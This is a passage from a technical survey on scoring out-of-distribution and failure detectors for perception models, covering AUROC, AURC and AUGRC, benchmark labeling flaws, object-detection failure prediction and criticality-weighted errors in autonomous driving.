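| "Out" images | Detector | AUROC | AUTC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ODIN | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet | SNGP | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14.1% |
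| House numbers | ODIN | 89.9% | 40.4% | 50.9% |
| House numbers | SNGP | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5.0% |

On TinyImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC although it misses three times as many images at this threshold. But AUTC did indicate where the threshold mattered most, since for each detector, moving the threshold changed the miss rate more on the "out" datasets with worse AUTC. The researchers recommend also reporting errors at a fixed threshold, chosen without looking at the test data and kept the same for every "out" dataset.

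A 2025 study of arc welding, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, points out that AUTC still relies on membership labels.

### "Out" images with familiar content

Every measure so far also depends on the test images being correctly labeled as in or out of distribution. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the "out" datasets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers for objects from ImageNet's thousand categories. They found such objects in 59.5 percent of the images from Places (a collection of scenes), 57.0 percent of those from Species (a collection of living things), and only 4.9 percent of those from OpenImage-O. Some of the overlap comes from similar categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, and some from incidental objects, such as a plate in a photograph of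 a table knife.

The test counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts such an image. If a perfect detector scored these images like any other familiar ones, it would rank them correctly against the familiar images only half the time, and its AUROC on Places would be about 1 − 0.595/2, or 70 percent. This may lower the scores of better classifiers more. In one example, a strong network recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet category, beside an empty desert road, and the test counted its confidence as an error. A weaker network recognised nothing and got credit for rejecting the image.

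He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, found the same fault in a benchmark for networks that locate objects. The benchmark labels whole images, so every object the network finds in an "out" image counts as unfamiliar. Of 1,852 "out" images, 104 contained familiar objects such as cars. The networks were good at finding these objects, which made up about 13 percent of all detections in the set. The labeling errors raised the measured miss rate by 9.85 percentage points for a network trained on everyday photographs and by 5.58 for one trained on street scenes.

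The "in" images had the opposite fault, since about 17 percent of the street scenes contained an unfamiliar kind of object. If the detector rightly flags such an object, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, so the experimenter has to loosen the threshold to accept 95 percent of the supposedly familiar objects. He and colleagues found the mislabelled objects with another trained network, so their counts are estimates.

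### Differences in style

Contaminated test sets make detectors look worse than they are. Differences in style between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images can make detectors look better than they are, because a detector may respond to the style rather than to the new objects.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to reduce such differences in style. On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, three newer detectors beat the softmax baseline by 3.3 to 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of the three was 0.7 points ahead and another was 0.3 points behind. The two sets also contain different categories (ImageNet-OOD leaves out all living things), so style may not account for the whole change.

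Other tests by the same researchers give more direct evidence that detectors respond to style. They compared novel objects from ImageNet-OOD with sketches of ImageNet's own categories. A detector of new categories should give the novel objects higher alarm scores, but all nine detectors had an AUROC below 50 percent, which means they tended to give the sketches higher scores. Softmax came closest to 50. In another test, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier was 98 percent confident of the right answer afterwards. The ReAct detector rated the photograph as more familiar than 99 percent of the novel images before the zoom, but only 61 percent after it.

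Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should have no basis for rating one image as more familiar than another, and their AUROC should be about 50 percent. But they rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD, their AUROC stayed near 50 percent.

For networks that locate objects, scoring patches of empty background can show whether a detector is responding to the photographs rather than the objects in them. For each detected object, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed a box of the same size in a part of the same image where the network had found nothing. The detector should not be able to separate the boxes in "in" images from those in "out" images, so its AUROC should be near 50 percent. In three of four dataset pairings, it was within 6 points of that. In the fourth it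 was 73.5 percent, so some of the detector's 94.5 percent on real objects in that pairing may reflect the photographs and not the objects.

A detector that has learned what one place looks like may fail in another. When Rashidi tested the surveillance detectors on footage from a different dataset, their average AUROC fell from 70 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The network with the best result on familiar cameras had the largest drop on new ones.

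An average over many kinds of image can also hide a complete failure on one of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled a set of 5,879 images and checked each one for ImageNet objects. The best detector on this set, a large pretrained network with the Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 84 percent of the donuts and 98 percent of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often misclassified as sea lions. With another network, the same distance accepted every all-black and every all-white image. A covered or broken camera could produce such images, so the researchers suggest reporting a detector's average along with the number of these simple tests it fails.

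### Comparing methods during development

Researchers still have a good reason to use AUROC. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), which proposes a detector based on statistical tests, notes that AUROC compares detectors without relying on a single threshold. Someone developing a detector may not know how many false alarms a future user will tolerate or how rare unfamiliar inputs will be. AUROC requires neither figure, and it stays the same when the proportion of out-of-distribution images changes.

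Some evidence suggests that the choice of measure often makes little difference to which method ranks first. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) ranked 20 alarm scores in 48 settings, first by a measure of undetected errors that covers all thresholds, then by the error rate at a single threshold. In 83 percent of the settings, the winner on the first measure was also in the leading group on the second. The leading groups were larger at the single threshold, averaging 4.1 members instead of 2.5, which makes agreement more likely.

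The humanoid monitors fit this pattern at the top of the table, where RAPT was best on both measures. AUROC was a reasonable guide to which monitor to develop further, but an engineer could not have inferred from RAPT's AUROC of 0.92 that it would miss 28 percent of the faults at the chosen false-alarm rate. Even the ranking is fair only if flaws in the test set affect all methods equally. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four "out" datasets, the Mahalanobis detector's miss rate fell more than softmax's on all four.

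## How can a detector be scored on the errors it lets through?

A silent failure occurs when a model gets an input wrong and the monitor accepts the answer. The number of silent failures depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the monitor ranks errors above correct answers. Failure AUROC measures only the ranking. Researchers who study selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer, have developed scores that combine the model's error rate with the monitor's ranking.

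### Risk and coverage

A monitor's coverage is the share of inputs on which it accepts the model's answer. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) distinguish two measures of the errors that remain at a given coverage:

selective risk = accepted errors / accepted inputs

generalized risk = accepted errors / all inputs

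Selective risk is the chance that an answer the monitor has accepted is wrong. A doctor could use it to tell a patient how far to trust an accepted diagnosis. Generalized risk is the chance, before the monitor has accepted or rejected a new input, that the input will end in a silent failure. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

Suppose a model makes ten predictions and gets two of them wrong. We sort the predictions by the monitor's alarm score, from lowest to highest, and accept them one at a time.

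| Accepted so far | Latest prediction | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | right | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | right | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | right | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | right | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | right | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | wrong | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | right | 20% | 20% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here the risk stays at zero up to a coverage of 20 percent, then jumps to 33 percent when the monitor accepts the first error. It falls to 12.5 percent as the monitor accepts five more correct answers, rises to 22 percent with the second error, and ends at 20 percent, the model's error rate without a monitor. An engineer who can tolerate errors in 15 percent of accepted answers could accept eight of the ten predictions. The curve for generalized risk never falls, because accepting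 another correct answer doesn't remove an error that was already accepted.

### How extra errors can raise failure AUROC

Some monitors change the predictions of the classifier they monitor. Training the monitor and classifier together, or averaging the classifier's output over several runs, changes which inputs the classifier gets wrong. Each monitor then has its own set of failure labels, so comparing monitors by failure AUROC scores each one against different labels.

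Failure AUROC can rise even when the classifier gets worse and the monitor gets no better at catching the original errors. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong and its monitor has a failure AUROC of 0.80. Training the classifier together with a new monitor causes ten more errors, all with higher alarm scores than any correct answer. If the new monitor separates the ten old errors from the correct answers as well as the old monitor did, the failure AUROC rises to 0.90, the average of 0.80 for the old errors and 1 for the new ones.

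*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. Three monitors give identical confidence scores, but the one that has made the classifier less accurate gets the best failure AUROC.

They also found a less extreme case in their experiments. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true category. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier many times (50 in these tests) with random parts switched off and averages the softmax outputs. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the better failure AUROC, 88.9 percent against 87.5, but averaging over dropout made the classifier more accurate, 75.5 percent against 73.3. An engineer can't tell from either pair of numbers alone which system would have fewer silent failures.

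### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Jaeger and colleagues recommended settling such cases with AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For the ten predictions above, it is 0.164. On CIFAR-100, dropout had an AURC of 0.067 and ConfidNet 0.073, which makes dropout the better choice despite its lower failure AUROC.

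Traub and colleagues, a group that includes Jaeger, later objected that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. An error near the top of the ranking makes up a large share of the few answers accepted so far, which raises the selective risk steeply. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out the exact weight. If G is the share of predictions that are less confident than the error, the error counts

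−ln(1 − G)

An error in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69. An error with higher confidence than 99 percent of predictions has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much, and one above 99.9 percent has a weight of 6.9.

This can reverse a comparison between monitors. Suppose a second monitor is applied to a model that is also right on eight of ten predictions, but the errors are in fifth and sixth place instead of third and ninth. The second monitor is worse at ranking errors, with a failure AUROC of 0.50 against 0.56. But its AURC is better, 0.149 against 0.164, because its curve lacks the early jump.

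Traub and colleagues found a real example on CIFAR-10 when they compared dropout with Deep Gamblers, a method that trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and failure AUROC, but worse AURC. Its classifier made 446 errors, four of which produced the first four peaks of its risk-coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 27 percent. The most confident errors of both methods were on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels, so a few labelling mistakes may decide a comparison by AURC.

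An engineer who plans to accept only the most confident answers has reason to care about errors among them. The selective risk at the planned coverage measures those errors directly, without averaging over levels of coverage that nobody intends to use.

### Averaging generalized risk instead

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk and take the area under that curve, which they call AUGRC. It is the rate of silent failures averaged over all levels of coverage. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and lower is better. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it depends only on the model's accuracy (acc) and the failure AUROC:

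AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

To see why, draw two inputs at random and use the first one's alarm score as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the second input is an error and the monitor accepts it. Both inputs are errors with probability (1 − acc)², and in half of those cases the second has the lower alarm score, so the monitor accepts it, which gives the last term. The first input is a correct answer and the second an error with probability acc × (1 − acc), and in those cases the monitor gives the error the lower alarm score, and so accepts it, with probability 1 − failure AUROC.

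AUGRC weights each error by G, so an error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as one in the middle. Confident errors still count for more, because more thresholds let them through. AUGRC is 0.09 for the ten predictions with errors in third and ninth place and 0.10 for the monitor with errors in fifth and sixth place, so the better ranking now gets the better score.

The formula also shows how much a good ranking can make up for a weaker model:

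| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Ranking term | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Error-rate term | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| AUGRC | 0.014 | 0.028 |

System B has the better ranking but twice system A's risk of silent failure. Even a perfect monitor would lower system B's risk only to 0.020, which is still higher than system A's risk with an imperfect monitor.

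*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of predictions about rare diseases, points out that AUGRC must rank two alarm scores for the same unaltered model in the same order as failure AUROC, because the model's accuracy is the same for both. AUGRC can add information only if the monitors change the model or an engineer is comparing whole systems.

Like AUROC, AUGRC averages over thresholds that may be useless in practice. In one comparison in the same study, the score with the better curve was 8.2 percentage points behind at the chosen threshold, although that gap was too uncertain to tell which score was better. Traub and colleagues suggest using only part of the area when some levels of risk or coverage are known to be irrelevant.

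AUGRC also gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as any other error unless the experimenter replaces the binary right-or-wrong loss with a graded one. The definition of generalized risk allows a graded loss, but the formula above then no longer applies.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare monitors from research fields that had each used their own tests. They trained classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the SVHN house numbers, wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam), tissue images from hospitals (CAMELYON-17) and a regrouped version of ImageNet (BREEDS). They then tested each classifier on ordinary test images and on several kinds of shift:

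- Corruptions such as blur and noise, with 15 types at five strengths, applied to the CIFAR images.
- Unfamiliar varieties of known categories, such as a breed of animal absent from the training data, or images from a different hospital or camera site.
- Novel classes, both similar to the training categories and very different from them.

The monitors included softmax, the largest logit, several dropout-based scores, ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor that trains the network to estimate its own confidence. Most tests used convolutional networks. The researchers repeated many of them with a vision transformer and added the Mahalanobis distance as another monitor.

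The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the convolutional networks. The last column mixes CIFAR-100 images with novel objects from TinyImageNet.

| Monitor | iWildCam, ordinary | iWildCam, shifted | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, novel objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.3 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 321 |
| Softmax with dropout | 52.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 | 318 |
| Largest logit | 90.2 | 87.8 | 94.0 | 270 |
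| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 88.8 | 285 |
| Deep Gamblers | 101 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 291 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 100 | 97.5 | 338 |

No method beat the softmax baseline across all the tests. Softmax, plain or averaged over dropout, was generally at or near the top except on novel classes. Other methods did better on particular datasets, but not consistently. For example, on tissue images from familiar hospitals, Deep Gamblers scored 4.08 and plain softmax 10.1 (lower is better), but on images from other hospitals Deep Gamblers scored 218 and softmax 143.

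Methods designed for OOD detection did best on novel classes, particularly those very different from the training data. With the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance scored 222 on TinyImageNet objects, compared with 255 for softmax. On unfamiliar varieties of CIFAR-100's own categories, the Mahalanobis distance scored 158, compared with 70 for softmax.

In the novel-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, because these would have diluted the comparison. This isolates the ability to detect novel objects, but a monitor in use has to deal with both novel objects and misclassified familiar ones at once.

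They also found that rounding can unfairly lower softmax's score. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the computer may round the highest probability to exactly 1, so predictions with different confidence get the same value. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82 percent of predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64 bits raised softmax's failure AUROC from 85.9 to 94.9 percent. Some published gains over softmax may therefore come from rounding in the softmax baseline.

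Improving the classifier often reduced silent failures more than changing the monitor did. On BREEDS, replacing the convolutional network with the transformer raised accuracy from 92.7 to 97.9 percent and cut softmax's AURC from 8.19 to 1.89, although the failure AUROC rose only from 93.8 to 94.3 percent.

### How AUGRC changes the rankings

Traub and colleagues rescored FD-Shifts with AUGRC, comparing 13 monitors on the ordinary test images of the six datasets. The top three monitors changed on five of the six datasets. In the CIFAR-10 example above, Deep Gamblers rose from eighth place to third, while the dropout score fell from fifth to seventh.

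To check whether these changes were due to chance in the choice of test images, they resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks. The order was stable under each measure, which suggests that the difference comes from the measures. The main finding still held after the change of measure. No monitor consistently beat softmax across all tests, although averaging over dropout improved softmax in most of them.

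AUGRC is hard to interpret when novel objects dominate a test. In one test, about a quarter of the images are from CIFAR-10 and the rest are house numbers, which the classifier always gets wrong. The classifier's overall accuracy is therefore only 24.6 percent, and even a perfect monitor would have an AUGRC of about 0.284. Softmax scored 0.291 and the best monitors scored 0.287. Nearly all of each score comes from the share of house numbers, which the experimenter chose.

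### Scoring each kind of input separately

Averly and Chao avoid this problem by reporting separate results for familiar, shifted and novel inputs. In all three groups, their model-specific framework labels each input by whether the classifier fails on it. They set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 percent of the familiar images that the classifier gets right, then measure how the monitor handles the other inputs.

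| Input | Classifier's answer | Monitor should | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | right | accept | fixed at 95% accepted |
| Familiar | wrong | reject | share accepted |
| Covariate shift | right | accept | F1 score |
| Covariate shift | wrong | reject | F1 score |
| Novel class | always wrong | reject | share accepted |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of accepted shifted images that the classifier got right, and recall is the share of correctly classified shifted images that the monitor accepted. The score falls if the monitor accepts many errors or rejects many correct answers.

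The comparison excludes ReAct because that method can change the classifier's answers. Comparisons using AURC or AUGRC can include such methods, since both metrics take accuracy into account.

Softmax was usually the best of the five detectors on both shifted and familiar images. The difficult part was accepting shifted images that the classifier got right while rejecting familiar ones that it got wrong, because their scores overlap. Softmax separated these two groups much better than the energy score did.

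Errors from more accurate classifiers were generally easier to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that included heavier data augmentation and softened labels. It was more accurate than many of the others, but its errors on familiar images were harder to detect. Averly and Chao suspect that some of these training techniques make networks more overconfident.

With separate results for familiar inputs and novel objects, an engineer can recalculate the total errors accepted for a different mix of inputs. Suppose the classifier gets 5 percent of familiar inputs wrong. Monitor A accepts 40 percent of those errors and 30 percent of novel objects, while monitor B accepts 60 percent of those errors and 10 percent of novel objects.

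| Novel objects among 10,000 inputs | Silent failures with A | Silent failures with B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 228 | 307 |
| 2,000 | 760 | 440 |

Monitor A is better when novel objects are rare, and monitor B is better when they are common. An AUGRC computed on only one of these mixes would not show that the ranking changes.

### Is softmax still hard to beat?

Work from 2026 mostly supports softmax as a single score for errors on known categories, but gives some reason to add a second score for novel objects. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested monitors on mixtures of familiar and novel images from the OpenOOD benchmark. They counted classification errors as failures, along with any novel images the monitor accepted. They also tried pairs of scores, so the system accepted an answer only if it passed both a softmax threshold and a threshold on an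 OOD score.

The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000, separately for OpenOOD's near and far groups of novel images.

| Monitor | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |
| Softmax and energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |

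Among single scores, softmax was the best on ImageNet with near images and second best with far images. On CIFAR-100 with far images, energy and several other scores beat softmax. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax cut AURC on ImageNet by about a fifth with far images but by only 6 percent with near ones.

A pair of scores can't do worse than softmax alone in this table, because the thresholds are the best ones for the test images at each coverage, and the second can be set low enough to reject nothing. Li and colleagues therefore ran a fairer check, choosing thresholds on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images and testing them on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The F1 score for accepting correct answers was 24.4 for softmax alone, 24.9 for ReAct alone and 26.0 for the pair. With the best thresholds for the test images, the pair would have scored 31.9. Adding the second score helped, but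 the gain was smaller than the loss from using thresholds chosen on a different kind of novel image.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that feature-based detectors, including ViM and the Mahalanobis distance, consistently predict errors less well than softmax. Combining feature information with softmax helps most where softmax ranks errors poorly, as with weak networks, and helps little where softmax is already good. This may explain why *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that adding a feature-distance signal to softmax confidence and entropy made error detection worse on a fairly accurate classifier with ten categories.

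*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at detecting errors. But it cites a benchmark of medical images under shift in which no single score was always best. Softmax is therefore a sensible baseline, but engineers still need to test the alternatives on their own model and inputs.

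### Retesting after a model update

One objection to failure scores is that they hold for only one model, so engineers must measure them again after every update. Results in FD-Shifts support this objection. Averaging over dropout improved softmax's AURC on ordinary wildlife photographs from 62.3 to 52.6 with the convolutional network, but worsened it from 86.1 to 113 with the transformer. An engineer who switched from the convolutional network to the transformer and kept the dropout monitor would have made the system worse without noticing.

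Retesting takes little effort if the old test set still represents the conditions of use, because its correct answers have not changed. Traub and colleagues could compute AUGRC for a test set in less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

Scoring becomes expensive when conditions change and someone has to label new images. Comparing two models by accuracy requires labels only for the images on which they disagree, because every other image counts the same for both. This shortcut fails for AUGRC, because an error that both models make adds more to the score of the more confident model.

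Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared models in 108 tests on nine datasets. Labeling only the images on which the models disagreed was always enough to choose between them by accuracy, but never enough to choose by AUGRC. In tests with pretrained image classifiers, finding the confidence score with the lowest AUGRC required between 68 and 91 percent of 10,000 labels. Accepting any confidence score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the lowest reduced this to between 50 and 67 percent.

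These figures apply when an engineer must be certain which candidate would win if every image were labeled. An engineer who can accept a margin of error could label a random sample instead, and might need far fewer labels when the candidates differ clearly.

Most detectors need retesting after a model update even when they are scored on membership labels, because they compute their alarm scores from the model's features or logits, which the update changes. The autoencoder in Borg and colleagues' braking system is an exception because it examines the image directly. Retraining the pedestrian network wouldn't change the autoencoder's alarm scores for a given set of image patches, but it could change how many of the network's errors the autoencoder catches.

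## Which errors of a perception model endanger people?

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a pedestrian-detection network can find three people in an image, miss a fourth and report a fifth who isn't there. Scoring a monitor on such errors therefore requires first deciding what counts as an error. It also requires deciding whether all errors count equally, since missing a person in the car's path is more dangerous than missing someone on a distant pavement.

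### What counts as an error?

A network that locates objects draws a box around each one. Experimenters often judge a box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the boxes have the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the IoU is 0.5. That box counts as a correct detection if the required minimum is 0.5, but as two errors, a missed object and a false detection, if the minimum is 0.7. Many of the false detections in Borg and colleagues' braking system were boxes around real objects that overlapped the true box too little.

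Another test uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating the Consequences of Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, tested nine networks on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. They measured average precision, which summarises precision and recall over many confidence thresholds and is 1 for a perfect network. For cars, one camera-based network scored 0.12 when its boxes had to be within half a metre of the true position, and 0.80 when they could be up to 4 metres away. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that under a 2-metre limit, a car placed 2.1 metres from its true position counts as missed, although a vehicle's planning software might cope with the error.

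Missed objects and false detections also require different monitors. The autoencoder in the braking system examines a patch of the image around each detected pedestrian, so it can reject a false detection. If the network misses someone, there is no patch to examine. A monitor that warns of missed people has to check areas where the network detected no one, and the simplest way is to assess the whole image.

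When failure labels describe whole images, a common-sense rule is to call an image unsafe if the network misses anyone in it, but this rule labels crowded images unsafe more often. If a network detects each person with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, it misses someone in 10 percent of images with one person and in 65 percent of images with ten. The label also doesn't distinguish an image with one missed person from an image with six.

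### Predicting missed people

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) used this rule to test monitors for YOLOv8, a widely used object-locating network. The paper's own monitor, KGFP, compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a network trained on images without labels. Two small networks convert both sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers, and the angle between the vectors is the alarm score. The small networks are trained to make this angle small when YOLOv8 has found everyone and large when it has missed someone.

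The researchers compared KGFP with three OOD detectors adapted to YOLOv8's features. KNN is a nearest-neighbour score, ViM measures how far features depart from their usual directions of variation, and GRAM checks whether relations between features stay within the range seen in training. The test set was 2,693 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, with 10,777 people marked. They also used COCO-O, which contains drawings, paintings, tattoos and other unusual renderings, along with photographs taken in bad weather.

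The table gives the percentage of people YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. DINO-MLP is a simpler failure predictor that uses only DINO's features.

| Monitor | Trained on failure labels | COCO | COCO-O, bad weather | COCO-O, average of six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3 | 66.1 | 29.1 |
| GRAM | no | 65.4 | 67.8 | 29.8 |
| KNN | no | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| ViM | no | 65.5 | 67.3 | 32.4 |
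| DINO-MLP | yes | 69.1 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
| KGFP | yes | 84.5 | 71.4 | 34.2 |

On ordinary photographs, KGFP reduced the share of people missed in accepted images from 35.7 to 15.5 percent. The three OOD detectors barely changed that share, and their failure AUROC was between 52 and 55 percent, close to guessing, compared with 92.9 percent for KGFP. Most of YOLOv8's failures on these photographs evidently had little to do with how unfamiliar the image was.

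All the monitors had a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A false positive here is an alarm on a safe image, one in which YOLOv8 had found everyone, so each threshold was meant to reject 5 percent of those images. The monitors could still reject very different numbers of images overall, because the rate doesn't limit how many unsafe images they reject. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report these totals.

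We can estimate how many images each detector rejects if we assume, as in the earlier example of a car's camera, that the alarm scores are normally distributed with equal spread. Given their failure AUROCs, KGFP then rejects about 67 percent of unsafe images and KNN about 7 percent. If half of 1,000 images are unsafe, KGFP rejects about 360 images in total and KNN about 60. KGFP's higher recall would therefore come with much lower coverage. However, rejecting more images would not have helped the OOD detectors much. Averaged over all false-positive rates, recall in accepted images was only 66.6 percent for KNN, compared with 90.4 percent for KGFP.

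The actual false-positive rate may also differ from 5 percent. The researchers set the thresholds on COCO training images that they had kept out of KGFP's training, but YOLOv8 had been trained on those images and may behave differently on new ones.

KGFP also had more information than the OOD detectors in this comparison. It learned from tens of thousands of images labeled safe or unsafe, whereas the OOD detectors were fitted only to safe ones. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the comparison with DINO-MLP fairer, since DINO-MLP used the same labels as KGFP. When they kept KGFP's combination of YOLOv8 and DINO features but replaced the angle with an ordinary trained classifier, recall fell only from 84.5 to 83.7 percent on COCO and stayed at 34.2 percent on COCO-O. The failure labels and the combined features seem to contribute much more to the improvement than the angle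 does.

KGFP's advantage was smaller and less consistent under visual shift. ViM did better than KGFP on sketches (34.1 versus 29.5 percent), and KNN did better on handmade objects (38.5 versus 37.0). The OOD detectors may have improved because YOLOv8 often fails on images in very unusual styles, which makes unfamiliarity a better sign of failure. The paper's conclusion gives KGFP's recall as 85 percent on both familiar and novel images, but its results table gives 34.2 percent for the novel ones. In the novel images that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 still missed about two thirds of the people. The thresholds were set on COCO, and the number of images rejected in each new group is again unknown, so some differences may reflect how many images each monitor rejected.

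### Rejecting pixels

Some perception models perform semantic segmentation, assigning a category, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. A monitor can reject part of an image and keep the rest. Coverage here is the share of labeled pixels for which the system keeps a prediction.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested this with three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. For each pixel, they measured the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and its typical correct output for the predicted category. They defined risk as 1 − IoU on the accepted pixels, which rises when the network misses part of a category or wrongly assigns pixels to it. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15 percent with at least 50 percent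 of pixels accepted.

The table shows how much of the image each network could cover, as a percentage, without exceeding the permitted risk.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 86.2 | 46.4 | 93.5 |
| A2D2, southern Germany | 0.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

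On Cityscapes, rejecting less than 1 percent of the pixels lowered PSPNet's risk from 17.5 to 15 percent. On the American images, none of the networks could meet the risk limit without rejecting almost all pixels. The best network had a risk of 28.6 percent when it covered half of the pixels. In several tests, a stricter threshold even raised PSPNet's risk, because the monitor discarded correctly classified pixels and kept misclassified ones.

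These results are a best case in one respect, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold within each image's own range of distances, which they say is infeasible in operation. The results may be too pessimistic in another respect, because part of the measured error may come from the labels. The datasets differ in camera position and labeling rules, and A2D2 divides some categories more finely than Cityscapes does.

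Even an accurate count of wrong pixels is a poor measure of danger. Missing a distant child who is stepping into the road produces far fewer wrong pixels than mistaking a strip of road for pavement, but it is more likely to hurt someone.

### Weighting objects by distance and direction

*Detecting What Matters* (2025), which concerns unfamiliar objects on the road, notes that distant objects often have no influence on what a vehicle does next. Ceccarelli and Montecchi turned this idea into a weight between 0 and 1 for each object. They assume that the car and the object keep their present speeds and directions, then compute the distance between them now (d), the closest distance they will reach (r) and the time until then (t). Each value gives a partial weight:

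κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²)

κ_r = max(0, 1 − (r/R)²)

κ_t = max(0, 1 − (t/T)²)

D, R and T are limits beyond which the partial weight is zero. The object's full weight, called its criticality, is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

If any partial weight is 1, the criticality is 1.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its network misses two pedestrians, both 20 metres ahead. One is crossing from the right, 3 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, so the car will hit this pedestrian in 2 seconds. The other is waiting 6 metres to the left of the path. We can weight the two pedestrians with two sets of limits that Ceccarelli and Montecchi used in their tests.

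| | Crossing pedestrian | Waiting pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 20.2 m | 20.9 m |
| Closest distance | 0 m | 6 m |
| Time until then | 2 s | 2 s |
| Criticality with limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Criticality with limits of 20 m, 25 m and 10 s | 1.00 | 0.998 |

Missing the crossing pedestrian counts more than three times as much as missing the waiting one under the narrow limits, but almost the same under the wide limits, because 6 metres is close compared with 25 and 2 seconds is short compared with 10. The formula can separate dangerous errors from harmless ones only if someone chooses limits that suit the road and the vehicle.

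Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights to adapt recall and precision. Their safety-weighted recall is roughly the found objects' share of the total criticality. If a network finds only the crossing pedestrian, its ordinary recall is 50 percent and its weighted recall with the narrow limits is 1/1.3, or 77 percent. If it finds only the waiting pedestrian, the weighted recall is 23 percent. In the weighted precision, an invented object lowers the score more the closer it seems to the car or its path, since a closer object is more likely to cause needless braking.

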